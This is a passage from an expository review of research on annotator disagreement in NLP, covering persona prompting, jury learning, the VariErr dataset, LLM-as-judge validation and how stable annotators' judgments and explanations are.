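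The group labels were uncertain too. Jakobsen and colleagues excluded 185 of their 929 recruits, many of them because the ethnicity they reported in the survey didn't match the one on their recruitment profile. This often happened with people recruited as Latino who identified as white in the survey. The researchers point out that these mismatches aren't necessarily errors, since many people identify with more than one ethnicity.

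### Asking a language model to play a person

Researchers can tell a large language model whom to imitate, which allows a more direct test. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, gave three models from 2025 the same film reviews and common-sense questions. They asked each model for a label and the words that justified it. Sometimes they told the model to answer as someone from one of the groups, such as a 25-year-old white man.

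The models' reasons matched those of older white annotators best, with or without a persona. No persona significantly improved the match with the group it was meant to represent, and some made the match worse. Each model also tended to choose the same words across its twelve personas, with alphas from 0.63 to 0.89.

On posts from HateXplain, Yang and colleagues found that personas often improved one model's labels but never significantly improved the words that any model chose to justify its labels. The personas did change how the models wrote. One model, playing someone with no formal education, wrote "I ain't never been to school much" before explaining its label. This stereotyped voice does not show that the model knew what such a person would consider offensive.

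The advantage for older white annotators may still be a quirk of the people Jakobsen and colleagues recruited, because Yang and colleagues tested new models on the same people's highlights. However, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared language models' judgments about what is reasonable, a common standard in law, with people's judgments. Every family of models was modestly but consistently closer to older, white, male and more educated respondents than to their counterparts. This makes it more likely that models generally match those groups better, though the study compared judgments and not the reasons behind them.

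### Learning one person's judgments

Researchers can train a model on a person's past answers instead of describing the person to it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Jury Learning* because classifier designers need to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people do. They used about 108,000 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of more than 17,000 annotators.

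Their model works much like a film recommendation system. It learns a set of numbers to represent each comment, each annotator and each group annotators belong to, such as women or conservatives. It combines these numbers to predict how a particular person would rate a comment that nobody in the training data has rated.

| What the model used | Average error in predicting one person's rating |
|---|---|
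| The comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the person's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the person's groups and the person's identity | 0.61 |

Users can then assemble a jury by choosing, for example, how many of its twelve members should be women or Black. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and takes the median of those averages. Juries designed by 16 moderators of online communities had 2.9 times the share of non-white members found in the original data, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

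A jury still merges its members' views. If six members would rate a comment 0 and six would rate it 4, the jury's rating is 2, which none of them would give. Jury learning still requires this compromise, but it makes someone choose openly whose judgments are included. It also predicts only ratings, so a jury could reach the right verdict without the model having learned any member's reasons.

Two studies from 2026 also tried to predict annotators' reasons, using the labels and explanations that VariErr's four annotators gave for about 500 pairs of sentences. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained a model to predict each annotator's labels and write an explanation as that annotator would. Their better version scored 93.9 out of 100 on the labels, but its explanations scored only 53.4 on similarity in meaning to the annotators' own. It scored highest on the fourth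 annotator's labels (95.5) and lowest on that annotator's explanations (45.8). Predicting someone's labels well is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured their reasons, although each annotator's test set had only about 50 annotations.

Sarumi and colleagues also credit the explanations with improving the label predictions, which had scored 70.5 in their earlier work. It's hard to see how the explanations could have helped, because the researchers froze the part of the model that predicts labels before training the better version to write explanations.

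Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used the other annotators' explanations as a contrast. They first trained a small language model on one person's labels and explanations. They then showed it pairs of responses to the same item, one by that person and one by another annotator who had chosen the same label, and trained it to prefer the first. For each pair, training reduces the loss

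L = −log σ(β[r(target) − r(other)])

Here r is the logarithm of the factor by which the model's probability of writing a response has changed since the start of this second stage. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to that difference. The loss falls as the target's response gains probability relative to the other one. Chen and colleagues treat the other response as a valid explanation that a different person gave.

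Prompting a model with examples of a person's work gave limited and unstable results. Training on the person's annotations worked better, and contrasting them with other annotators' made the imitation even easier to recognise. But people can be recognised by features that have little to do with how they reason. Features such as length, negation and use of the first person were enough to identify which of the four annotators had written a single explanation 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best method that used the meaning of the text reached only 57%. Human checks suggested that the trained models also preserved annotators' patterns of reasoning, but a test based on recognition alone could reward a model for copying someone's style.

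### How well groups predict individuals

The results from *Jury Learning* also support an objection to using groups as standards. Knowing a person's groups reduced the error in predicting their judgments by only 0.09, while knowing the individual as well reduced it by a further 0.20. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) similarly found that training large language models on people's gender, age, race and education barely improved predictions of their judgments, but training on their own past annotations improved the predictions considerably.

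*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition in which teams predicted both the spread of judgments and individual annotators' answers. The winning team's predictions improved greatly when its model was shown an annotator's earlier answers, but demographic details barely helped. Another team, which used a smaller model, did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Demographic details may help more when a model has little other information.

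Fleisig and colleagues describe hate speech research in which race, social media use and opinions about whether toxic content is a problem helped to predict disagreement, but gender and education didn't. Xu and Jurgens warn of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. If a young Black annotator marks the same words as most older white annotators, a reference for young Black people won't match that annotator's marks.

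One reply is to use individuals rather than groups as the standard. The competition gives this some support, because the three systems that best predicted the spread all calculated it from predictions for individuals. But the approach requires a record of each person's judgments, which most users of a system have never provided. All the annotators in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would work for anyone new. Even for familiar annotators, prediction could be difficult. On irony, with 506 annotators, only the winning system did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, with an error rate of 28.9% against 31.6%.

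Another reply is that groups can be useful for checking a model even if they predict individuals poorly. In Gordon and colleagues' data, the model that used only the comment had an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. That model was less accurate for Black annotators, whether or not they think alike. When the model also used people's groups and identities, the errors fell to 0.65 and 0.62. These results are a good reason to report scores by group, but they don't make a group's average opinion a standard for its members.

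### Where to stop dividing people

The number of groups also has no natural limit. Jakobsen and colleagues had six. Splitting each of these by gender (three categories), education (four) and politics (three) would have produced 216. Only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in Gordon and colleagues' test data were Hispanic, male and conservative, and dividing them further by age or religion would have left even fewer in each group.

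Dividing annotators into smaller groups can make a model look unfair when it isn't. Suppose a model's true score is 0.30 for everyone, and scores on single items again have a standard deviation of 0.2. If researchers divide 1,044 judgments among six groups, the lowest group's score will typically be about 0.28. If they divide them among 216 groups, with about five judgments each, the lowest will typically be about 0.05. The lowest score falls because smaller groups have noisier averages and there are more of them.

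Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the groups in advance for a particular purpose and collecting enough judgments from each. A forum that wants to protect religious minorities, for example, can recruit people from those minorities. Models can also use information from similar annotators, and Xu and Jurgens find that methods that do this have been the most successful. Gordon and colleagues' model had its lowest error, 0.57, for Hispanic annotators, even though they were the smallest racial group reported. But Gordon and colleagues warn that relying too much on similar annotators could erase what is distinctive about a small group. None of these methods can determine which groups ought to count.

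### Whether anyone can be wrong

If each person sets their own standard, it can seem that nobody's reasoning is ever wrong. Suppose annotator C marked words 6 and 7 because C misread word 6 as a slur. A reference that treats C's marks as C's standard would reward a model for reproducing the misreading. Similarly, someone who adds price cuts of 20% and 30% to get 50% would be right by their own standard.

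A perspectivist can reply that a person's answer on one occasion may not match their standard. If C objects to slurs and marks word 6, which isn't one, C has misapplied their own standard and would probably withdraw the mark on a second look. A reference for C should therefore draw on many of C's judgments, or on judgments that C has reviewed. This allows for mistakes, but it requires people to judge in reasonably stable ways.

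Basile and colleagues also deny that any judgment is completely private, because people share a language and a culture. They place tasks on a spectrum from almost objective to almost subjective, and expect less disagreement near the objective end. But agreement alone can't show where a task belongs. They cite a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian tumours, yet few patients would accept that each pathologist is right by their own standard. For tasks like this, Basile and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the most reliable people, which assumes that some are closer to the truth than others.

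Quality control has the same difficulty, because removing annotators who often disagree with the rest may also remove the minority views researchers wanted to keep. Fleisig and colleagues suggest testing annotators on a few items so clear that no reasonable person could disagree about them. This can catch people who aren't paying attention, but someone still has to decide which items are that clear.

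The reply about slips doesn't cover an annotator who is consistently unreasonable. Suppose an annotator has marked every mention of a particular religion as offensive for years, and would do so again after a second look. A model that learned this habit would match the annotator's standard perfectly. Researchers can call the reasoning bad only if they have a test that doesn't depend on whether the annotator accepts it.

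## The view that any reason that survives scrutiny should count

One possible test is whether other competent people accept the reason when they see it. The annotator who marks every mention of a particular religion would presumably fail, because most people would deny that naming a religion makes a post offensive. Annotator C, who marked words 6 and 7 of the eight-word post, might pass, because A and B may agree that those words are offensive once C points them out, even though they didn't mark them.

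On this view, a model's reasoning is human-aligned if competent people would accept it after examining it carefully. An item can have several acceptable reasons, and a model needs to give only one of them. It doesn't have to give the majority's reason, or weight each reason by the number of people who gave it. Some items, such as the sum about the two price cuts, have only one acceptable answer, so on arithmetic this view should give the same result as the view that there is one right reference.

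### Producing a reason and accepting one

People who highlight words or write explanations usually give a reason that comes to mind and then stop, which doesn't mean they reject every other reason. For example, two annotators gave different reasons for saying that being sick of winter contradicts being sick of summer. Nobody asked either of them about the other's reason, and they might have accepted both.

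In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to judge explanations instead of writing them. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, questions with the correct answers and had it explain the answers. The workers then compared its explanations with ones people had written. On one set of common-sense questions, the workers preferred GPT-3's explanation 79% of the time and the human one 7% of the time, but many of the human explanations in that set were ungrammatical. On a set with better human explanations, the result was nearly a tie, 46% to 45%. For natural language inference, the workers preferred the human explanations by 50% to 41%.

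Brandl and Eberle mention this result as a caveat to their comparison of human and model rationales. A model's rationales could match people's poorly and still be ones that people would accept, or even prefer.

### How VariErr separates error from variation

Sarumi, Chen and their colleagues used the VariErr dataset to imitate individual annotators, but its original purpose was to separate annotation errors from legitimate differences. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, built it in two rounds:

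1. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items. They could choose more than one label per item, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without the authors' names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Four judgments on each pair made 7,732 in total.

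A label stays if at least one of the people who chose it said "yes" to their own explanation in the second round. Otherwise it counts as an error. An item can keep several labels because the procedure, unlike ordinary adjudication, doesn't make annotators settle on one answer.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also recorded whether each pair was approved by at least two of the three annotators who hadn't written it. The table counts each label once per item, no matter how many people chose it.

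| | Pairs | Labels | Labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Pairs their authors approved | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Pairs the author's peers approved | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The authors themselves judged 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) to be errors. The rate is probably lower in ordinary data, because earlier annotators had disagreed on all 500 items. The rise in alpha to 0.69 is partly automatic, because peers tend to reject labels that only one person chose, and removing those labels makes the annotators look more alike.

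One item shows how the two kinds of approval can differ. The first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators proposed all three labels:

| Label | Explanation | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | It's 5 dollars for a piece of newspaper | Nobody, including its author |
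| Neutral | The text gives the lowest price, not the highest | All four |
| Contradiction | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Two of the three peers, but not its author |

Annotator 4 wrote only the first explanation, but in the second round rejected it and accepted the other two. Anyone who knew only annotator 4's original label would have been wrong about which reasons they accepted. Annotator 2 wrote the third explanation but no longer accepted it, so "contradiction" counts as an error even though two other people thought the explanation made sense.

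Unpopular labels were often not errors by this definition. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had labels from 100 crowd workers for each of the same 500 items. Of the 100 VariErr labels that the fewest crowd workers had chosen, only 35 were errors. At least one VariErr annotator stood by each of the other 65 after reading everyone's explanations. This is good evidence that a rare answer needn't be a slip, though people can also stand by a bad answer.

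For that reason, the authors' approval isn't a sufficient test for this view. The peers' approval is closer to what the view requires, and it is stricter, removing 236 labels (27%) instead of 129. Peers often rejected explanations for "neutral" that their authors still accepted. Of the 153 that failed at least one test, 92 failed only with the peers. Chew and colleagues have since used VariErr to test their statistical model of annotation error.

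Removing the errors from VariErr made models trained on it worse at predicting the spread of the crowd's judgments. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, trained two small models on VariErr's labels, with and without the 129 errors, and compared their predictions on other items with the share of crowd workers who chose each label. Without the errors, the Kullback–Leibler divergence rose from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both models. This may be partly because the training gave equal weight to every label left on an item, so an item with one label left was treated as unanimous. The crowd workers never reviewed their answers, so there's no reason to expect the labels that survive review to appear in the crowd's proportions. The result could still count against the second round for someone who wants models to match the crowd's spread.

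### Scoring against the closest accepted reason

With several acceptable reasons, the natural score is the model's match with whichever one it comes closest to. If R is the set of accepted reasons for an item and M is the set of words the model displays, the best-match score is

S(M) = max F1(M, r), over all r in R

The scores for the eight-word post depend on whether C's reason is in the set.

| | All three reasons accepted | C's reason rejected |
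|---|---|---|
| Model Y (6, 7) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Model X (2, 3) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model Z (2, 3, 6, 7) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Program that marks everything | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Model Y came last of the three models under the majority's reference, the word-by-word soft reference and the average over annotators. Under this view it comes first, as long as C's reason survives scrutiny. If other people reject that reason, perhaps because C misread word 6 as a slur, Y's score drops to zero and X leads.

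Z scores poorly because best-match scoring penalises it for giving two reasons at once. That may be unfair, because A, B and C might all accept Z's four words if they saw them. The four words include everything C marked and both words that A and B agreed on. The score compares models only with reasons the annotators gave, which may be a small part of what people would accept.

Critics can object that Y gets a perfect score for copying one eccentric annotator. Scoring each model against every pair of annotators in turn, leaving out the third, would reduce the problem by lowering Y's average to 0.67 while X kept its 0.80. But Y would lose points only because a single annotator gave its reason, and on this view that isn't a fault. A better reply is that C's reason has to pass scrutiny before it enters the set. If it does, Y has given an acceptable reason, although this doesn't show that Y reasons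 like most people.

Scrutinizing a model's reasons one item at a time can't reveal that it keeps changing its standard. Annotator D objects to slurs, and annotator E objects to threats. A model could call one post offensive because it contains a slur, then call a similar post harmless because it contains no threat. Each answer might match a reason that people accept, but no one person would give both. Researchers would also have to compare the model's reasons across posts.

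Best-match scores also rise with the number of accepted reasons. Suppose a program marks three of eight words at random. Against one three-word reference, its average token-F1 is 0.38. If people also accept a second reason made of three different words, the average rises to 0.54. A higher score on a dataset with more annotators may therefore reflect only the larger number of accepted reasons. Researchers can correct for this by reporting what random marking would score against the same reasons.

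### Asking which answers are acceptable

People could avoid the limits of a stored set by judging each model's reasons directly, but that requires new judgments for every model. Researchers often use another language model as the judge instead, and choose the judge that agrees best with human ratings. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of collecting those ratings can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge.

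Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which people must pick one option even if they find several reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues also consider response sets, in which people select every option they find reasonable. If a comment can be rated "toxic" or "not toxic", there are two forced choices but three response sets, because someone can accept both ratings. The two ways of asking are related as follows:

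P(chooses "toxic") = P(accepts only "toxic") + f × P(accepts both)

Here f is the share who choose "toxic" among people who accept both ratings. Suppose 40% of one group accept only "toxic" and the other 60% accept only "not toxic". In a second group, 10% accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic", and 60% accept both and choose between them at random. In each group, 40% choose "toxic". But 40% of the first group find "toxic" acceptable, compared with 70% of the second.

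An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that this loss is general. Even if nobody makes mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only when every possible response set has its own option. Adding "both are reasonable" to the toxicity question would therefore solve the problem. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with enough options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with too few.

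Forced choice can favour the wrong judge because people and models may break ties differently. Suppose a person accepts both "toxic" and "not toxic" as ratings and picks "not toxic". One automated judge also accepts both but picks "toxic", while another accepts only "not toxic". Under forced choice, the second judge gets full marks and the first gets none, even though the first shares the person's view.

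Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. The judges that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. Since 31% was the largest gap, the choice of method will often matter less.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as good performance. One test in the earlier version was whether a judge would block the same outputs as people, based on people's response sets. A researcher who believes each output has one right rating could reject that standard. Existing datasets also rarely contain response sets. For comments rated by forced choice, the earlier version had to assume what share of the people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that rating. The best judge changed as the assumed share increased.

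The experiments covered only ratings, but annotators could select reasons in the same way. Researchers could show people the words that A, B and C marked and ask them to tick every set that justifies calling the post offensive. VariErr's second round does much the same with written explanations.

### Whether people accept too much

The test would be useless if people accepted any fluent reason, and Wiegreffe and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that they might. Workers' ratings of whether an explanation was acceptable correlated at 0.31 with its grammar, 0.22 with whether it supported the answer, and only 0.05 with whether it added information. All these correlations are weak, so good grammar alone doesn't explain what people accept.

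Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested the effect of fluent arguments more directly. They had GPT-4o argue for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 common-sense questions. Five people per condition then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study. The averages across the two sources of questions are as follows.

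| | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answers | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, and arguments against lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a point. Ratings of right answers fell even when people read an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing that something obvious is "plausible" can make readers suspect it is only plausible. Differences between the two studies may also have contributed to the drop.

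Arguments swayed people, but the average wrong answer still rated below 3, the score for "plausible", even with an argument in its favour. When people read arguments for and against an answer, the ratings of wrong answers didn't rise. This suggests that judges should see the objections to a reason as well as the reason itself. However, reading both arguments also lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.7 points, which narrowed their lead over wrong answers by about a third.

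Automated judges need the same care. In Palta and colleagues' study, arguments in favour of wrong answers raised language models' ratings of those answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. Zuo and colleagues had four open models from 2024 repeat VariErr's procedure, first writing explanations and then scoring them from 0 to 1. Although the prompt allowed the models to skip labels they couldn't justify, three wrote explanations for all three labels on every item, and the fourth nearly did. The models' average scores for their own explanations ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 when they scored each one separately, and from 0.50 to 0.73 when they saw all their explanations for an item together. Even then, they kept about 2.4 labels per item, compared with 1.50 for VariErr's annotators.

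These results also make VariErr's second round harder to interpret. Annotators read each other's explanations before deciding whether to stand by their own. Annotator 2 may have withdrawn "contradiction" because they noticed a mistake or because the two explanations for "neutral" persuaded them. The procedure counts the label as an error in either case. Adding a step in which annotators review their own explanations before seeing anyone else's would help distinguish the two cases.

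### Ranking reasons and settling disputes

A set of acceptable reasons doesn't show which of them is best. Suppose words 2 and 3 of the post are a threat and words 6 and 7 are a mild insult. People might accept either as a reason to call the post offensive, so a model that noticed only the insult could get a perfect best-match score even though it missed the threat, which matters more.

Researchers can record the share of people who accept each reason instead of a simple yes or no. Unlike the values in a soft reference, these shares don't have to add up to 1. For example, 95% of people could accept the threat as a reason and 60% could accept the insult, even if nearly everyone who highlighted words marked only the threat. But everyone may accept a trivial reason, so wide acceptance doesn't show that a reason is good. Researchers can assess quality directly by asking people which of two reasons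 is better, but people often disagree. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' comparisons between human and GPT-3 explanations, alpha ranged from 0.2 to 0.5.

People also disagree about whether a reason is acceptable. Three workers judged each of GPT-3's explanations, and all three accepted only 46% of the explanations for common-sense questions and 32% for natural language inference. REVEAL's annotators, who judged ready-made steps, often disagreed too. Asking people to judge reasons instead of producing them therefore moves some of the disagreement to the judging.

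A defender can reply that disagreement at this stage is more informative. A and C may mark different words without disagreeing, but if A reads C's reason and rejects it, they do disagree, and A can say why. Sometimes the rejection will show only that A lacks C's knowledge. If word 6 is a coded insult that only members of the targeted group recognise, A may reject the highlight alone but accept it with an explanation. People judging a reason should therefore see the explanation as well as the marked words, even though a fluent explanation might persuade them of something false.

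Someone still has to decide how much acceptance is enough. Guerdan and colleagues treat an option as acceptable if the share of people who include it reaches a cutoff, and they regard choosing the cutoff as a policy decision. Suppose everyone accepts A's and B's reasons for the eight-word post, but only B and C accept C's. With a cutoff of one half, C's reason counts and Model Y leads with 1.00. If acceptance must be unanimous, C's reason doesn't count, so Y scores zero and Model X leads.

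## Whether disagreement is carelessness or a stable difference between people

Whether annotator C's reason should count depends partly on why C gave it. If C marked words 6 and 7 by mistake, C will probably mark different words next time, but if C has a different idea of what makes a post offensive, C should mark the same words again. More generally, disagreement that comes from error should disappear when people repeat the task or think about it more, while disagreement that comes from each person setting their own standard should persist.

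Asking an annotator the same question again only shows whether the judgment is stable, though, not whether it is right. Someone without medical knowledge may reject the same true medical claim every time. Someone who finds two answers equally reasonable may pick one today and the other next month without making a mistake either time.

Few researchers measure how often annotators agree with themselves when they label the same item again. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported this. The practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) rarely measured it either. One of them pointed out that people's understanding of a category changes as they label more data, which is another reason their answers might differ the second time.

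### Asking the same people twice

Abercrombie and colleagues chose 50 items that earlier annotators had disagreed about from each of four datasets. Crowd workers labelled the items twice, two weeks apart. On average, the 16 who finished gave the same answer both times for 74.2% of the items. Two different people gave the same answer 66.7% of the time.

The gap between those two figures shows how much of the disagreement is stable. Suppose everyone has a 70% chance of calling a certain post offensive. Any two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), whether they come from two people or from one person on two occasions. Now suppose instead that 70% of people always call the post offensive and 30% never do. Two people chosen at random will still differ 42% of the time, but nobody will ever contradict themselves. The share of disagreement that comes from stable differences is therefore

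stable share = 1 − (disagreement with oneself / disagreement with others)

For the four tasks, this gives the following.

| Task | Disagreement with oneself | Disagreement with others | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a post offensive? | 25.6% | 31.7% | 19% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 30.8% | 36.4% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 27.4% | 41.4% | 34% |
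| Does a word such as "it" refer to anything? | 19.5% | 23.8% | 18% |
| All four | 25.8% | 33.3% | 23% |

Less than a quarter of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. Even that may be too high, because anyone who remembered their first answer would have looked more consistent than they were. Of the 30 people who started, 14 didn't finish, and those who did may have been more careful than most. Each task had only 50 items, so the gap between the two kinds of disagreement is uncertain by three or four percentage points per task.

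The stable share of disagreement was, if anything, largest in natural language inference, which researchers often treat as objective. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected judgments about offence and sentiment to be more subjective.

They also hoped to sort individual items by the cause of disagreement. An item would be subjective if people agreed with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they didn't agree with themselves either. This put 14.5% of the items in the subjective group and 36.5% in the ambiguous one. But when two researchers classified the items by hand, their classifications were not significantly related to these groups. The two researchers also hardly agreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks, so the check may have failed because the hand classifications were unreliable.

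Some judgments are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then re-rated some of the pairs after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their scores changed little, even though people agreed with each other less about similarity in meaning than about similarity in form.

### Careless or undecided?

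People who change their answers may have been careless, or they may have been undecided both times. VariErr helps to separate these possibilities because its annotators reviewed their own explanations instead of labelling the items again. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that the annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. When Abercrombie and colleagues had workers relabel items from the same underlying collection, the workers changed their answers 27.4% of the time.

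If people reject only 11% of their earlier answers but would replace 27%, many of the changes aren't corrections, as one would expect if people find more than one answer acceptable. The comparison is rough because VariErr's annotators were graduate students and one of the researchers, and they could see their original reasons during the review.

After this review, VariErr's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Disagreement relative to chance therefore fell from 0.65 to 0.50, or by about 23%, so most of it remained.

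Confidence ratings also suggest that careless guessing is not the main cause. Riedler and colleagues asked the people in their text and image study to rate their confidence in each label from 1 to 6. For the captions, average confidence was 5.39 when all five people agreed, 4.94 when one dissented, and 4.67 when they split three to two. The ratings for photographs were almost the same. Riedler and colleagues conclude that people can hold competing interpretations confidently.

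Still, average confidence fell from 5.39 to 4.67 on the disputed items, which is more than it usually varies between items with the same level of agreement. Some people were probably torn. High confidence doesn't rule out error, since someone who has misread a sentence usually doesn't know it.

A weak preference is also less likely to last. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot responses and repeat the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 58.6% when their first preference had been slight, which implies a rate of about 74% for the other comparisons.

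de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read before they chose between two responses. The text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and they agreed less when they spent longer reading and moved between the texts more often. If haste caused most disagreement, the opposite should have happened. Haste probably caused some of it, though. People agreed more when they went back to reread a response, and they often skipped the ends of responses.

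Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers don't express an opinion. One person rated the same chatbot greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. These ratings seem unlikely to reflect three different opinions. When people rated two harmful requests with the same meaning but different wording, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues report that such inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so removing inattentive workers wouldn't eliminate them.

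Removing inconsistent annotators could also remove a point of view. In the data on harmful requests, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. But an annotator who gives nearly every request the top score has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may simply favour strict annotators.

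Most of these studies concern labels and ratings. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people repeat their reasons. Its annotators listed the faults in descriptions of 30 video clips and later listed them again. For the Italian descriptions, the annotators' agreement with their own earlier lists had a kappa of 0.66 for wording that sounded too English but only 0.19 for missing names. Whether a name is missing depends little on taste, so the annotators probably overlooked some omissions in one round or the other. People who mark words can also overlook some. If C leaves words 2 and 3 unmarked, C may have rejected them or never noticed them.

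### Separating items, people and pairs

Chew and colleagues try to measure the sources of disagreement statistically. In the rival version of their equation, each person can have their own true label for an item:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the reading of item j that people share, and δ_ij is how much annotator i's reading consistently differs from it. People can still fail to express their own reading. In one of Chew and colleagues' examples, two people think sarcasm is offensive, but one of them regularly misses it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss," so that person's labels are stable but wrong by their own standard.

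To see which version fits VariErr better, Chew and colleagues modelled the second round, in which all four annotators judged everyone's explanations. The model predicts the log-odds that judge k will accept the explanation that annotator i wrote for item j:

log-odds = α + item_j + judge_k + author_i + pair_ik

The constant α sets the overall acceptance rate, and each other term has a variance that shows how much it matters.

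| Component | What a large variance would mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Some people accept more explanations than others do | 1.16 |
| Item | Explanations for some items are harder to accept | 0.94 |
| Pair | Some people are especially likely to accept a particular person's explanations | 0.23 |
| Author | Some people write more acceptable explanations | 0.02 |

The judge component makes up 49% of the total, the item 40%, the pair 10% and the author 1%. Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits the individual version better because so much depends on who is judging.

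That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. A large judge component shows that some people are stricter than others about what makes sense, but two people can differ in strictness and still read every sentence the same way. The pair component is better evidence of shared interpretations, but it is small. It also includes people judging their own explanations, so it may partly reflect a preference for their own work. Chew and colleagues wrote that individual standards should make the author and pair components much larger than the item component, but both are smaller.

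The four percentages also leave out the variation that none of the components explains. In this kind of model, that variation is fixed at π²/3, or 3.29. When it is included, the judge accounts for 21% of the total, the item for 17% and the pair for 4%, while 58% remains unexplained. That 58% includes both slips and people's reactions to particular explanations.

Another of their analyses is more useful for finding carelessness. They defined an error as an explanation that the annotator who wrote it later rejected. The error rate varied greatly between annotators and hardly at all between items. The odds that annotators rejected their own explanations were also about a third lower on ambiguous items, where people disagree most. If errors caused that disagreement, annotators should have rejected their explanations more often on those items.

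Every estimate of how much people differ is based on only four annotators. Chew and colleagues describe their diagnostic as evidence for legitimate variation, not proof. They point out that two people may accept each other's explanations because they use the same faulty shortcut.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping disagreements between groups. It recovered the truth better than traditional ways of combining labels in a test on synthetic data, where the researchers knew which labels were noise, but nobody knows that for real annotators' labels.

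### Personal habits in explanations

If people have stable standards, each person's explanations should have something in common across items. Chen and colleagues looked for such patterns in VariErr by turning each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a classifier to identify which of the four annotators had written an explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

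With vectors that represented the item, label and explanation together, the classifier was right 41.9% of the time. Explanations of the same item are about the same subject, whoever writes them, and this hides most of what is personal. Chen and colleagues therefore made one vector for the item (e₀) and another for the label and explanation (e₂), and removed the part of e₂ that pointed in the same direction as e₀:

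e₄ = e₂ − (e₂ · e₀) e₀

After rescaling, this raised accuracy to 56.5%. They then averaged the vectors of several explanations by the same person, so that differences between items tended to cancel out. With 50 explanations in each average, accuracy reached 96.4%. The pattern was stronger in a second dataset, on whether two sentences are paraphrases.

The 96.4% shows that the habits are consistent but doesn't measure how large they are. One toss of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time reveals almost nothing about its bias, but a few thousand tosses leave little doubt that it is biased. Most of any single explanation still comes from the item or from chance.

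It's also unclear how many of these habits concern reasoning. Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times and found that annotators differed much more in features such as length and negation under the real names than under the shuffled ones. These differences are therefore not due to chance, but they may only be habits of style. The annotators also used the labels differently, with one choosing "neutral" most often and another choosing "contradiction" most often. This is better evidence that their judgments differ, though they may only have understood the instructions differently.

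### When the task leaves something out

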